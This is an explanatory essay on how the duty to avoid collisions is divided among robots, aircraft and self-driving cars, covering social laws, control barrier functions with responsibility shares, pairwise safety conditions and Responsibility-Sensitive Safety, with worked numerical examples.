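# Allocating responsibility for avoiding harm among interacting AI agents

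## What does it mean to give each agent a share of the duty to avoid harm?

Responsibility allocation means deciding in advance how much each agent must do to prevent a harm that any of several agents could prevent. Engineers face this problem with robots, cars, ships and aircraft. AI agents are programs that act with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. The problem also arises whenever AI agents with different principals interact.

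The simplest useful example is two robots moving towards each other in a corridor wide enough for both to pass. If each keeps going straight because its software predicts that the other will move aside, they collide. They also collide if one swerves to its own left and the other to its own right, because both move towards the same wall. Either robot could have prevented either crash by moving differently, and both may have perfect sensors and brakes. Two more cautious robots stop facing each other and stay there. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) notes that earlier studies trace such deadlocks to symmetry in the robots' positions, goals and velocities. Better software might not help, since two copies of a better program in mirror-image positions may still both wait.

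Each robot is the other's counterpart: an agent whose behaviour one can observe but not control. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, put the difficulty into a formula for aircraft-like vehicles, and a simplified version fits the corridor. Let *a* be how hard robot A accelerates away from robot B, and *b* how hard B accelerates away from A. The two stay safely apart if

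*a* + *b* ≥ *c*,

where *c* depends on their current positions and speeds. The condition is about the sum, but A chooses only *a* and cannot look up *b*. So A's designer has to put something in its place.

### Three designs and their costs

One option is a central controller that chooses both numbers. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered having robots on a collision course ask a traffic controller for advice, or, more drastically, having a single programmer write the behaviour of every robot. Either would solve the corridor problem. But they had in mind a planned Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, which would come and go and which members of the department would each program for themselves. Nobody would be in charge of all the robots, and a controller that handled every encounter might receive more requests than it could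 handle. Letting the robots negotiate directly removes the controller but still requires communication, possibly at every step. The objection to central control is stronger for self-driving cars. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, regard it as often unworkable there because of communication, the number of vehicles and the presence of human drivers.

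A designer who cannot control the counterpart can make the agent plan for the worst case, in which the counterpart does the most dangerous thing it is physically able to do. Suppose *c* is 4 and B could steer into A with strength 3, so that *b* might be −3. Robot A must then supply 7 by itself. If it can, it is safe whatever B does, without communication or trust, which is useful when the counterpart may be hostile. But if A can supply at most 5, no action meets this requirement, even though B is almost certainly not trying to hit anything.

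Roboticists call the result the freezing robot problem. In the original definition, which Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) quote in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. One cause is cautious prediction: the robot marks off everywhere that each nearby person might go, and together these areas cover the floor. Improving the predictions is not enough, according to an argument that *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) takes from earlier work. Even a robot that knew every pedestrian's exact path could freeze if its planner had no model of people cooperating with it.

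Sun and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with one robot and one pedestrian at a doorway that both could pass through at once. The robot first predicts the pedestrian's path and then plans around it. Because the prediction ignores the robot's own influence on the pedestrian, the predicted path goes straight through the door, and the robot dodges a person who would probably have made room. The case is constructed and its paths are computed, so it shows how this can happen but not how often. The robot's assumption is milder than a true worst case, since it expects the pedestrian to walk on and not to lunge at it, yet the robot still gives up a passage it could have had. Sun and colleagues also cite some experimental support for the general point. One experiment found a threefold loss of performance at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and in another, robots did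 not literally freeze until the density reached 0.55. Misjudging other people's willingness to make room therefore seems to reduce performance well before the robot stops.

The remaining design divides the work of avoiding harm among the agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose that every robot keep to the right of its path, which prevents all head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. They call such a rule a social law. Each programmer gives up some plans, here any that involve travelling on the left, and in return can rely on the others to do the same. An agent's share of responsibility is the part of the work that a rule assigns to it in advance.

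A rule can prevent collisions and still leave robots slow or stuck. For robots that cannot sense each other, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a law that keeps every robot moving along one fixed, snaking loop through an *n*-by-*n* grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the entire grid to reach a nearby square. The familiar rule of giving way to whoever comes from the right quickly produces deadlocks in its naive form. Shoham and Tennenholtz's more efficient law requires robots to perceive others one square away and includes detailed provisions about junctions.

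The shares do not have to be equal. Autenrieb and Spiller require only that, for every pair of vehicles in potential conflict, at least one has the duty to keep them apart, and they use an auction that favours giving this duty to the vehicle that expects to need less effort. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (2026) treats each share as a fraction of the total correction that the agents must make together. However the designer splits the work, robot A now relies on robot B, a drawback that the worst-case design avoids.

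### The conditional guarantee

Shoham and Tennenholtz promise that there will be no collisions "provided that all programmers abide by the law". This is a conditional guarantee, meaning a proof that no harm occurs if every agent keeps to its assigned behaviour.

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) gives a detailed example for cars on a grid of streets. Every car must always have a safe backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. No car may take an action that causes a collision or makes its own or another car's backup plan unsafe. The paper proves that if all cars start with a safe backup plan and follow these rules, they never collide. If every car has a safe backup plan at one time step, each has at least one permitted action. If each takes a permitted action, no cars collide during that step and all still have a safe backup plan at the next, so the same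 reasoning applies again.

The theorem's stated conditions are that all the cars are of one type and follow the protocol, messages between them arrive without error, every intersection has traffic lights, and each car starts with a safe backup plan. Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations on each of three maps and saw no collisions, as the theorem predicts. Every simulated car obeyed the protocol, so the simulations provide no evidence about what would happen if one car disobeyed it.

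They also point out that the cars could satisfy the safety theorem by stopping for ever, so they separately prove that every car eventually arrives, but only in sparse traffic. The simulations had more cars than that proof allows, and between 36 and 77 per cent of them reached their destinations within the 250 time steps, depending on the map.

Computer scientists have a general form for such promises, the assume-guarantee contract, which states that a component will behave in a specified way if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) applies the idea to traffic. Rules allot each vehicle a stretch of free space according to its rights, and if each drives safely within its own space, the whole system is safe. The theorem of Cosner and colleagues has the same structure. Each agent satisfies its own safety condition,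 and the proof adds these conditions together to get the one that a central controller would have enforced. The proof therefore requires every agent to comply.

The corridor formula shows why no division of the duty can remove the "provided that". Say A and B must each supply 2 of the required 4. If B supplies nothing, A's 2 is too little, even though A has followed the rule exactly. To be safe regardless of what B does, A would have to supply 7, as in the worst-case design, and B's share would be unnecessary. A's share must therefore be at least as large as the worst-case load to rule out every crash B could cause, and at that size the duty has not been divided.

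This holds even when one agent carries the whole duty of avoidance. Where two vehicles have no communication link, Autenrieb and Spiller let each assume that its neighbour will hold its course. A vehicle with no duty to avoid the other must still refrain from veering into it. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call the problem of guaranteeing anything for a single agent ill-posed without assumptions about the others. That may be slightly too strong, since worst-case planning succeeds when there is enough room, but even worst-case planning assumes limits on how fast the other agent can move.

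Keeping to the assigned behaviour can also be hard when agents perceive the same situation differently. In an example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, two cars approach an intersection on a yellow light. The first car's perception system wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red. The car assumes that the other has the same prediction and works out that both should slow down. The second car correctly predicts that the light will stay yellow long enough, assumes that the first car predicts this too, and works out that both should drive on. Each takes the action it calculated to be best, so the first stops, the second drives on, and they collide. The guarantee therefore requires both cars to run the agreed program and to have compatible information about the road.

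### Shares before the event, blame after it

An agent's share of responsibility is what it must do to avoid harm. Blame, as used here, is the part of a harm that someone attributes to an agent afterwards. Philosophers describe this as the difference between prospective and retrospective responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives an everyday example of a divided prospective duty, in which the doctor must prescribe the right drug and the patient must take it correctly. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) makes the same distinction for artificial agents, between an obligation to bring about or prevent something and accountability for something that has occurred.

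The two often go together. A captain is in charge of the ship's safety, so people hold the captain responsible for a wreck. But they can also differ, as in the corridor example. Suppose the rule is to keep right. Robot A moves to its right, but Robot B moves to its left because of a programming error, and they crash. Robot A did its full share. Yet its move is one of the causes of the crash, because the robots would have passed each other if A had moved left.

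Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, make the distinction exact with a game called matching pennies. Two players choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. This is the corridor example with heads and tails in place of right and left. After a mismatch, each player is causally responsible in their sense, because it would have avoided the mismatch by choosing differently while the other's choice stayed the same. Neither is responsible in the stronger sense they call strategic, which requires that the player could have ensured a good outcome given what it knew at the time. Before the choices are made, only the two players together can rule out a mismatch.

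Seen this way, a keep-right rule turns a task that only the pair could perform into two tasks, one for each robot to perform by itself. It also gives people a second way to assign blame. Phan-Minh and colleagues call an action blameworthy when an agent breaks its own guarantee, thereby violating what another agent was entitled to assume, and an unwanted situation follows. By that test, B is entirely at fault in the corridor, even though both robots contributed by the causal test. Because the tests answer different questions, people using different ones can argue for a long time about who was responsible.

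### In what sense an AI agent is responsible

For the purposes of these rules, a robot or program is responsible if a rule gives it a role (this robot must keep right) or if it helped cause an outcome (this robot's move helped to bring about the crash). It doesn't need a mind to be responsible in either sense. To use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people say that a faulty gasket was responsible for a breakdown without morally blaming the gasket.

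Moral responsibility requires more than the ability to carry out a share of the work. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, by Storrs-Fox, starts from the common view that an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet is not culpable, and Storrs-Fox reports that many recent authors say the same of AI systems. Storrs-Fox also argues that an organisation of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if humans play a suitable part in bringing it about, so a badly arranged organisation might do serious harm without itself being culpable. The claim about AI systems concerned those of 2024 and their near successors, and it could stop being true. The rules for dividing the work would not change if it did, because they only require agents that can carry out their shares.

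Legal responsibility need not follow moral fault. Someone who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner compensation without being to blame, and a car rental contract may make the driver pay part of the repair after an accident that was someone else's fault. The law can likewise make a person or company bear the cost of an AI agent's actions. So when a robot does less than its share, the moral or legal responsibility may rest with whoever built it, deployed it or gave it instructions. Shoham and Tennenholtz's account of social laws accordingly describes the programmers, rather than the robots, as obeying the laws.

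## How can the work of avoiding a collision be divided into numbers?

A designer must measure the work of avoiding a collision before dividing it. For two moving robots, A and B, the simplest measure is a change of velocity. Subtracting B's velocity from A's gives the relative velocity, which is how A appears to move when seen from B. If a straight line from A in that direction passes closer to B than the contact distance, the robots will collide unless at least one changes its motion. The relative velocities that lead to a collision form a cone, and the smallest sufficient correction is the shortest change that moves the relative velocity to the edge of the cone.

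In reciprocal collision avoidance, each robot makes half of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. Suppose robots A and B approach head-on at 1 m/s each, with their centres 5 m apart, and touch when their centres are 2 m apart. A's velocity relative to B is 2 m/s, pointing straight at B. The relative velocities that lead to a collision form a cone whose half-angle has a sine of 2/5, so the nearest edge is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 m/s away. Each robot changes its velocity by 0.4 m/s, mostly sideways and in opposite directions, and they just clear each other. When the approach is exactly head-on, the left and right edges are equally near, so the robots need a convention about which side to use. Any small offset makes one edge nearer, and both robots can work out which.

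If each robot made the whole change, the pair would swerve twice as far as necessary. Each might then find its old course clear, return to it and face the same collision again. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) reports that an earlier method, in which each robot picks a velocity outside the cone, is prone to this oscillation and that the reciprocal version is immune to it.

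The geometry assumes that both robots keep to their new velocities. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, object that this assumption severely limits a robot's options. They use a more general method that describes safety with a single number and limits how fast that number may fall.

### A limit on how fast safety may fall

Call the number *h*. It depends on the positions and speeds of all the agents, and it is zero or more when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. For two robots, *h* can be the distance between them minus the contact distance. The safe set is the collection of joint states in which *h* ≥ 0. The function *h* is a control barrier function if the agents always have some available action for which

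d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. When the robots are far apart, *h* may fall quickly. As they get closer the limit tightens, and at the boundary of the safe set *h* may not fall at all.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set exactly when *h* is not falling at the boundary. Some later methods required that *h* never fall anywhere, which would stop two robots from approaching each other even from a kilometre apart. The modern condition removes that restriction and still guarantees that the system stays in the set. Under mild assumptions it is also no stricter than necessary, because if any controller can keep the system in a bounded safe set, *h* meets the condition there.

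The simplest choice is α(*h*) = *h* per second. The condition then prevents *h* multiplied by *e*^*t* from decreasing, so *h* at time *t* is at least its starting value times *e*^(−*t*). This means *h* can keep shrinking towards zero but cannot become negative.

Engineers use the condition as a filter. A planner proposes an action without regard to collisions. If the action satisfies the condition, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

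### A separate condition for each agent

With *N* agents, the rate at which *h* changes has several parts. Let *F* be the rate at which *h* would change if no agent acted, and let *E*ᵢ be what agent *i* adds by its own action. The condition for the whole group is

*E*₁ + … + *E*ₙ + *F* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

As in the corridor, each agent chooses only its own term. The worst-case version replaces the other agents' terms with the lowest total they could physically produce:

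*E*ᵢ + (lowest possible total of the others' terms) + *F* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Cosner and colleagues replace this with what they call a responsibility-aware condition:

*E*ᵢ + (1/*N*)(α(*h*) + *F*) − γ(*i*, *x*) ≥ 0.

The middle term gives each agent an equal share of whatever the situation allows or demands, and γ(*i*, *x*) adjusts that share for agent *i* in joint state *x*. The agent must do more than an equal share if γ is positive, less if it is negative, and an equal share if it is zero. The γ values of all the agents must sum to at least zero, so that if one agent does less, the others together make up the difference.

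The proof takes two lines. If every agent satisfies its condition, add up all *N* of them. The *N* equal parts make one whole, which gives

*E*₁ + … + *E*ₙ + *F* + α(*h*) ≥ γ(1, *x*) + … + γ(*N*, *x*) ≥ 0.

This is the condition for the whole group, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. The theorem also has technical requirements, such as a smooth *h* and controllers that do not change abruptly. More practically, every agent must always have an action that satisfies its condition.

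The proof depends only on the sum of the γ values. *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2022) proves safety similarly for shares that multiply the common term instead of adding to it. Each robot in a pair gets a weight, and the two weights sum to one.

### Two robots on a line

Suppose robots A and B are 5 m apart and approaching each other on a line, and they collide when the distance falls to 2 m, so *h* = 3 m. Let each robot set its speed directly, so that *F* = 0, and let α(*h*) = *h* per second. The distance shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, so the condition for the pair limits that sum to 3 m/s. Each robot's planner proposes 2 m/s, which adds up to 4 m/s, so they must slow down by a total of 1 m/s.

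Each robot's own condition limits its speed to 1.5 − γ m/s. When γ is zero for both, A and B can each travel at 1.5 m/s, which is 0.5 m/s slower than planned. When γ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, the limits are 1.0 and 2.0 m/s, so A does all the slowing down and B keeps to its original plan. The closing speed is 3 m/s in both cases and both splits are safe, so safety alone does not determine which one to use.

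If both robots have a top speed of 2 m/s, the worst-case condition requires A to assume that B is approaching at 2 m/s, which limits A to 1 m/s. If B reasons the same way, they close at 2 m/s when 3 m/s would have been safe. In the notation of Cosner and colleagues, both robots have γ = 0.5, which adds up to more than safety requires. The unnecessary slowing gets worse as the gap shrinks, because each robot's speed limit is *h* − 2, and both stop with 2 m of free space still between them.

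Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, compared a shared-duty method with a worst-case method in simulations of crossing robots. With the same underlying planner, 97 per cent of robots in teams of ten reached their goals under shared duties, against 33 per cent under the worst-case method. In teams of thirty the figures were 90 and 1 per cent, so the worst-case method has little practical use in a crowd. In the larger teams, robots breached the safety distance more often under shared duties, about five times per run against one or two, though by less than 2 cm on average. The two methods also model the robots differently, so not all of the difference comes from sharing.

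Shared duties do not guarantee progress either. In the example with equal shares, both robots slow down as the gap closes and end up facing each other at the contact distance. Grover and colleagues prove more generally that if two robots start on a line, each with its goal behind the other, and each takes half of the constraint, they always stall at the safety distance. This happens however strongly either is steered towards its goal, because the calculation never produces a sideways movement. They prove the same for three identical robots that start at the corners of a triangle and have to cross its centre. In an experiment, three real robots stalled until a person intervened.

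An unequal split can change who gives way. If γ stays at 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, A's speed limit becomes negative once the gap is less than 1 m. A must then back away while B continues forwards.

All of this depends on both robots using the same numbers. *GJK-CBF* (2026) splits each pair's safety condition between the two robots, and its proof assumes perfect communication. Suppose that in the example B correctly measures the gap as 3.0 m but A measures it as 3.4 m. With equal shares, B may go at 1.5 m/s and A at 1.7 m/s, a total of 3.2 m/s when the true gap allows only 3.0 m/s. A disagreement about γ has a larger effect. If each robot uses −0.5 as its own γ, both go at 2 m/s and the pair breaks the safety condition, even though each robot stays within the limit it calculated.

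### When the robots cannot change speed at once

Real vehicles control their acceleration and need time to brake, so the distance between them is not a sufficient measure of safety. Wang and colleagues count a state as safe if the vehicles could still stop in time if both braked as hard as they can. With a gap of 3 m and a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s² each, this permits a closing speed of about 3.5 m/s. If only one vehicle could be relied on to brake, the limit would be about 2.4 m/s. The definition of a safe state therefore already includes the other vehicle's help, before anyone has divided the duty to avoid a collision. Cosner and colleagues instead look one second ahead, assume that both cars keep their speed and direction, and use the smallest distance between them in that second.

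A moving car keeps moving if nobody acts, so *F* can be strongly negative. When α(*h*) + *F* is also negative, the agents have to supply a correction. This is the corridor formula *a* + *b* ≥ *c*, with *c* = −(α(*h*) + *F*). If *c* = 4, as in the corridor example, setting γ to 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B changes their shares from 2 each to 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

Lyu and colleagues multiply the common term by weights, which they calculate from a score for how accommodating each robot should be. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In the example on the line, the common term is 3, so the less accommodating robot could go at up to 2.25 m/s and the other at up to 0.75 m/s. If the common term were −4, the same weights would give the less accommodating robot three-quarters of the work. The weights therefore work as intended only when the common term is positive, meaning there is some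 permission to divide. Cosner and colleagues note that the multiplicative model is limited to systems with no motion of their own, and they say the advantage of adding γ is that it avoids this limit.

The reversal may be useful for other purposes. Wang and colleagues make each robot's weight proportional to its maximum acceleration, so a robot that can accelerate faster gets more freedom when there is room and does more of the work of avoiding a collision when there is not.

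Physical limits can also rule out some splits. Suppose two robots, A and B, must together supply a correction of 2, and A can supply at most 0.5 and B at most 1.8. A's share can be no more than 25 per cent, and it must be at least 10 per cent because B can supply at most 90 per cent. Equal shares would fail because A cannot supply 1, even though the robots could avoid the collision with a different split. If B could supply only 1.2, no split would work, because the two could supply only 1.7 together. Kim and colleagues calculate the range of workable splits for each pair, and within it they give more of the work to the robot that can more easily return to its planned motion.

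In their simulations with thirty robots, some could only drive forwards. When the work of avoiding collisions was shared equally, these robots had no action that met all their duties in 13.5 per cent of control steps. Adjusting the shares to the robots' abilities reduced this to 6.6 per cent. The more manoeuvrable types rarely lacked such an action under either rule, so most of the benefit came from relieving the least capable robots. A designer could also base the shares on custom. Cosner and colleagues, for example, estimate γ from records of human driving.

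### Why designers work pair by pair, and what that loses

The condition of Cosner and colleagues holds for any number of agents, but applying it to a whole group can be wasteful. Suppose a third robot, C, stands elsewhere in the room while A and B approach each other as before. With *N* = 3 and every γ at zero, A and B may each move at 1 m/s, and the remaining 1 m/s goes to C, whose motion does not affect the gap between A and B. If the group instead had to supply a correction, C would be assigned a third of it, which C could not supply. Suitable γ values would fix this, but they would have to change whenever a different pair became the closest.

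Designers therefore usually write a separate condition for each pair, with *N* = 2 in each, as Cosner and colleagues do for cars. According to *GJK-CBF*, *N* robots have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 such conditions, and each robot handles at most *N* − 1. A team of thirty has 435 conditions, but no robot handles more than 29.

Computation also limits how many aircraft can be considered together. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) calculated every state from which two air taxis could still avoid each other. This took up to an hour on a graphics processor. Each additional aircraft adds another position, heading and speed to the calculation, and they consider it intractable to cover all possible combinations of aircraft.

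The pairwise method loses any check that an agent's duties are compatible. Suppose B is between A and C on a line, with a gap of 0.6 m on each side, and has γ = 0.5 in both pairs. B's permitted speed towards A is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 m/s, so it must back away from A. It must also back away from C for the same reason. B could meet either duty by itself, but not both. With equal shares, B could meet both by standing still.

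Choi and colleagues simulate three air taxis that cannot fly slower than 60 knots. At the start, every pair is in a state from which those two aircraft could avoid each other, and when only two fly, they do. When all three fly, they come too close despite trying to stay apart, because the turn that resolves one conflict worsens another. Researchers call such a state, which is safe for each pair but not for the group, a leaky corner. Choi and colleagues show that an aircraft stays out of these states if at most one other is near enough to endanger it by behaving in the worst possible way. But this result covers only that aircraft's own conflicts, and its neighbours may still obstruct each other. They point out that the collision-avoidance systems on today's airliners also assume that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and that earlier planning usually makes this true.

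The choice of shares affects how often such conflicts arise. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a small square, each able to accelerate only straight forwards or backwards. With equal shares, in about half of the control steps at least one vehicle had no action that met all its duties. They recalculated the shares at every step to give the worst-placed vehicle as much room as possible. In fleets of vehicles with differing abilities, this reduced the figure to 6.2 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent under a central controller. The number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160.

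Weighting the shares by ability, as Kim and colleagues did, helped very little in these simulations and left the figure at 49 per cent. The two results may not conflict, because Kim and colleagues counted failures per robot and gave their robots more space, while Sah and Keshavan deliberately created dense conflicts. Weights based on one pair at a time cannot reflect that a capable robot already has five other duties.

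Sah and Keshavan also prove that the agents may have a safe joint action that no split into shares allows, because their shares are fractions between 0 and 1. In the example of the two robots with *h* = 3 m, suppose that B cannot go slower than 4 m/s but A can reverse at 1 m/s. Reversing would keep them safe, yet B would need four-thirds of the available 3 m/s. Additive shares have no such limit. With γ = 2.5 for A and −2.5 for B, A must reverse at 1 m/s and B may go at 4 m/s. Suitable γ values exist for any safe joint action, since setting each γ so that the agent's condition holds with equality gives values that sum to at least zero. However, finding them this way requires already knowing a safe action for the whole group.

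The optimised shares have a similar drawback. Sah and Keshavan's calculation uses the state of every vehicle and then broadcasts the results, so a computer still has to observe all the vehicles even though each one chooses its own action. Autenrieb and Spiller's auction needs only messages between neighbours. It also reduces the number of duties, since three vehicles in mutual conflict can take one duty each instead of two. But each bid reflects the effort of avoiding a single neighbour, so a vehicle can win two duties that it cannot fulfil together, even if each would require little effort alone.

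## How does a driving rule decide which car must act?

Self-driving cars on a public road cannot rely on a central computer or on messages from other cars, so each has to work out its duties from what its sensors detect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

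RSS is a formal interpretation of the duty of care. In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, this duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable. RSS instead defines it using distances, speeds and accelerations that a computer can check at every moment.

The aim is that a car should never cause an accident. No car can be sure of never being in one. On a motorway with traffic on every side, the car in the middle can do nothing if its neighbours close in, and it could avoid such positions only by not driving. Human drivers cope by assuming that others will behave within reason, and RSS states those assumptions exactly. It has five common-sense rules:

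- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so. (This adds a duty to evade when another car misbehaves.)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted rules that keep traffic moving. They reject a reading of the duty of care that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because such a car would block the road. Finally, they wanted engineers to be able to prove that a car complies, because they think test driving cannot prove it. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

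### The safe following distance

On a single-lane road, the car behind must leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. Let *r* and *f* be the speeds of the rear and front cars. Let *t* be the rear car's response time, *a* the most it may accelerate during that time, and *b* the least it must brake afterwards. Let *B* be the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. The shortest safe distance is

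*d* = *rt* + ½*at*² + (*r* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *f*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative.

The first term is how far the rear car travels at its present speed before it responds. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates as hard as the rule allows during that time. The third is its braking distance from the resulting speed. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because that stretch of road will be free.

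Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². The first three terms are 10 m, 0.25 m and 55.1 m. Subtracting the last term, 25 m, gives a safe distance of 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel.

A car may follow more closely if it is committed to braking harder or responding faster. If the rear car were committed to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of 22 m would be enough. If it still braked at 4 m/s² but had a response time of 0.3 s, the distance would be 34.1 m. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives that response time as an example, alongside the same three acceleration values.

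The rear car's safety also depends on how hard the front car brakes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and a gap of 40.4 m is 5 m too short for a rear car that uses all its allowances. To be safe however hard the front car brakes, the rear car would have to treat it as already standing still. The last term would then disappear, and the required distance would rise to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this worst-case assumption because traffic could not flow normally at such distances.

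### The moment that decides who must act

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road (longitudinally) and across it (laterally), so RSS calls a situation dangerous when both distances are unsafe. The danger threshold is the moment the present danger began. Whichever distance became unsafe last determines the proper response, meaning the limits on speed changes that each car must then obey.

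When one car is behind another in the same lane, the lateral distance is already unsafe, so the danger begins when the longitudinal distance becomes too short. During its response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. It must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again. The front car has a lighter duty, which is not to brake harder than *B*.

If the cars are side by side, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe, and the danger begins when they get too close sideways. The safe lateral distance allows for both cars steering towards each other during the response time and then braking sideways, with a small margin left over. For example, with sideways limits of 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, the same response time of 0.5 s, and a margin of 10 cm, two cars driving straight need only about 16 cm between them. If one drifts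 towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 m. After the response time, each car must stop any sideways movement towards the other. A car driving straight already complies, so the drifting car must make almost all of the correction.

The order of events can matter more than the cars' final positions. Suppose cars A and B are both travelling at 20 m/s in the same lane, with B 15 m ahead, which is much too close. If B was in that lane all along and A caught up from behind, A had to brake. If B moved over from the next lane when it was only 15 m ahead, B had to stop moving sideways.

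When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, RSS requires both to brake, but the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. Suppose each travels at 10 m/s, and the car in its proper lane must brake at 2 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². With the earlier response time and acceleration limit, the car in its proper lane needs 35.5 m to stop and the other needs 20.4 m, so the danger begins when they are 55.9 m apart. Both must then brake to a halt. The split is unequal, like those in the previous section, but it depends on who has the right to the lane rather than who can manoeuvre better. The same definition covers a car that reverses quickly into a parking space and hits the car behind it.

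At a junction the cars follow different routes, so RSS decides which car must brake based on what was keeping them safe just before the danger threshold. If the car without priority could still have stopped before entering the other's route, that car must brake and the other may drive on normally. If one car was far enough behind the other to stop, the rear car must brake, even if it has priority. If the cars were safe only because they would have reached the crossing point at different times, both must brake.

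Under RSS, a car on a side road may merge in front of a car that has priority if that car has room to stop. A traffic light changes which route has priority but does not cancel the duty to brake when there is room. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light and enough room must brake for it. Likewise, when a pedestrian steps out against a red light, an approaching car at a safe distance must stop. If the car was too close to stop and hits the pedestrian, it is not held responsible.

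### Why cars that comply do not collide

The proof uses induction, like Cai and colleagues' proof for cars on a grid. Every pair of cars starts out safe, because a car may not set off while it is in a dangerous situation. The pair cannot collide unless a dangerous situation begins, because a collision requires both distances to be unsafe. When the danger begins, one of the distances has only just reached its minimum, which by definition leaves enough room for the proper response. If both cars respond properly, they do not collide before they are safe again or have stopped approaching each other. If they become safe again, the same argument applies from that point.

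Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that there would be no collisions if all road users complied. This guarantee holds only if everyone responds properly and stays within the assumed limits.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks the longitudinal part of the rule with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In the paper's model, the cars may choose any acceleration within their limits while the distance is safe, and must make the proper response when it is not. The key step is to show that, at every moment, the rear car would stop behind the front one even if the front car braked as hard as allowed and the rear car braked as gently as allowed. It follows that no sequence of permitted choices ends in a crash.

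The formula also provably gives the shortest safe distance under its assumptions. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. The 40.4 m in the example is therefore the exact minimum for those limits, with no extra margin for comfort.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved both results for oncoming cars, but they used one braking rate for both cars, so they did not verify the rule that the car on the wrong side must brake harder. They left the lateral rules for future work. The longitudinal argument does not apply directly to lateral motion, because a car must stop before it can reverse but can switch from drifting left to drifting right without a pause. The rule against cutting in therefore still relied on the original handwritten proof.

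A proof about a model applies to a real car only while the car behaves like the model. This model ignores tyre friction, for example. Strauss and Mitsch therefore used the proof to derive a monitor, which compares the car's behaviour with the model as it drives. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash.

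Covering real traffic is harder because, as Hasuo points out, each kind of driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of situations. As a partial remedy, Hasuo describes a car with two controllers. A complex one, which may include machine learning, drives while an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, but in situations without a rule, the complex controller has no backup.

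### One neighbour at a time

Each duty in RSS concerns one other road user. A car works out its proper response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit. In the previous section, a robot between two others could have a duty to back away from both at once. RSS avoids this conflict because its duties limit a car's movement along its own route and never require it to move away from another road user. For example, the middle car of three in a lane may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the car in front and at no more than 8 m/s² because of the car behind, and it can satisfy both limits.

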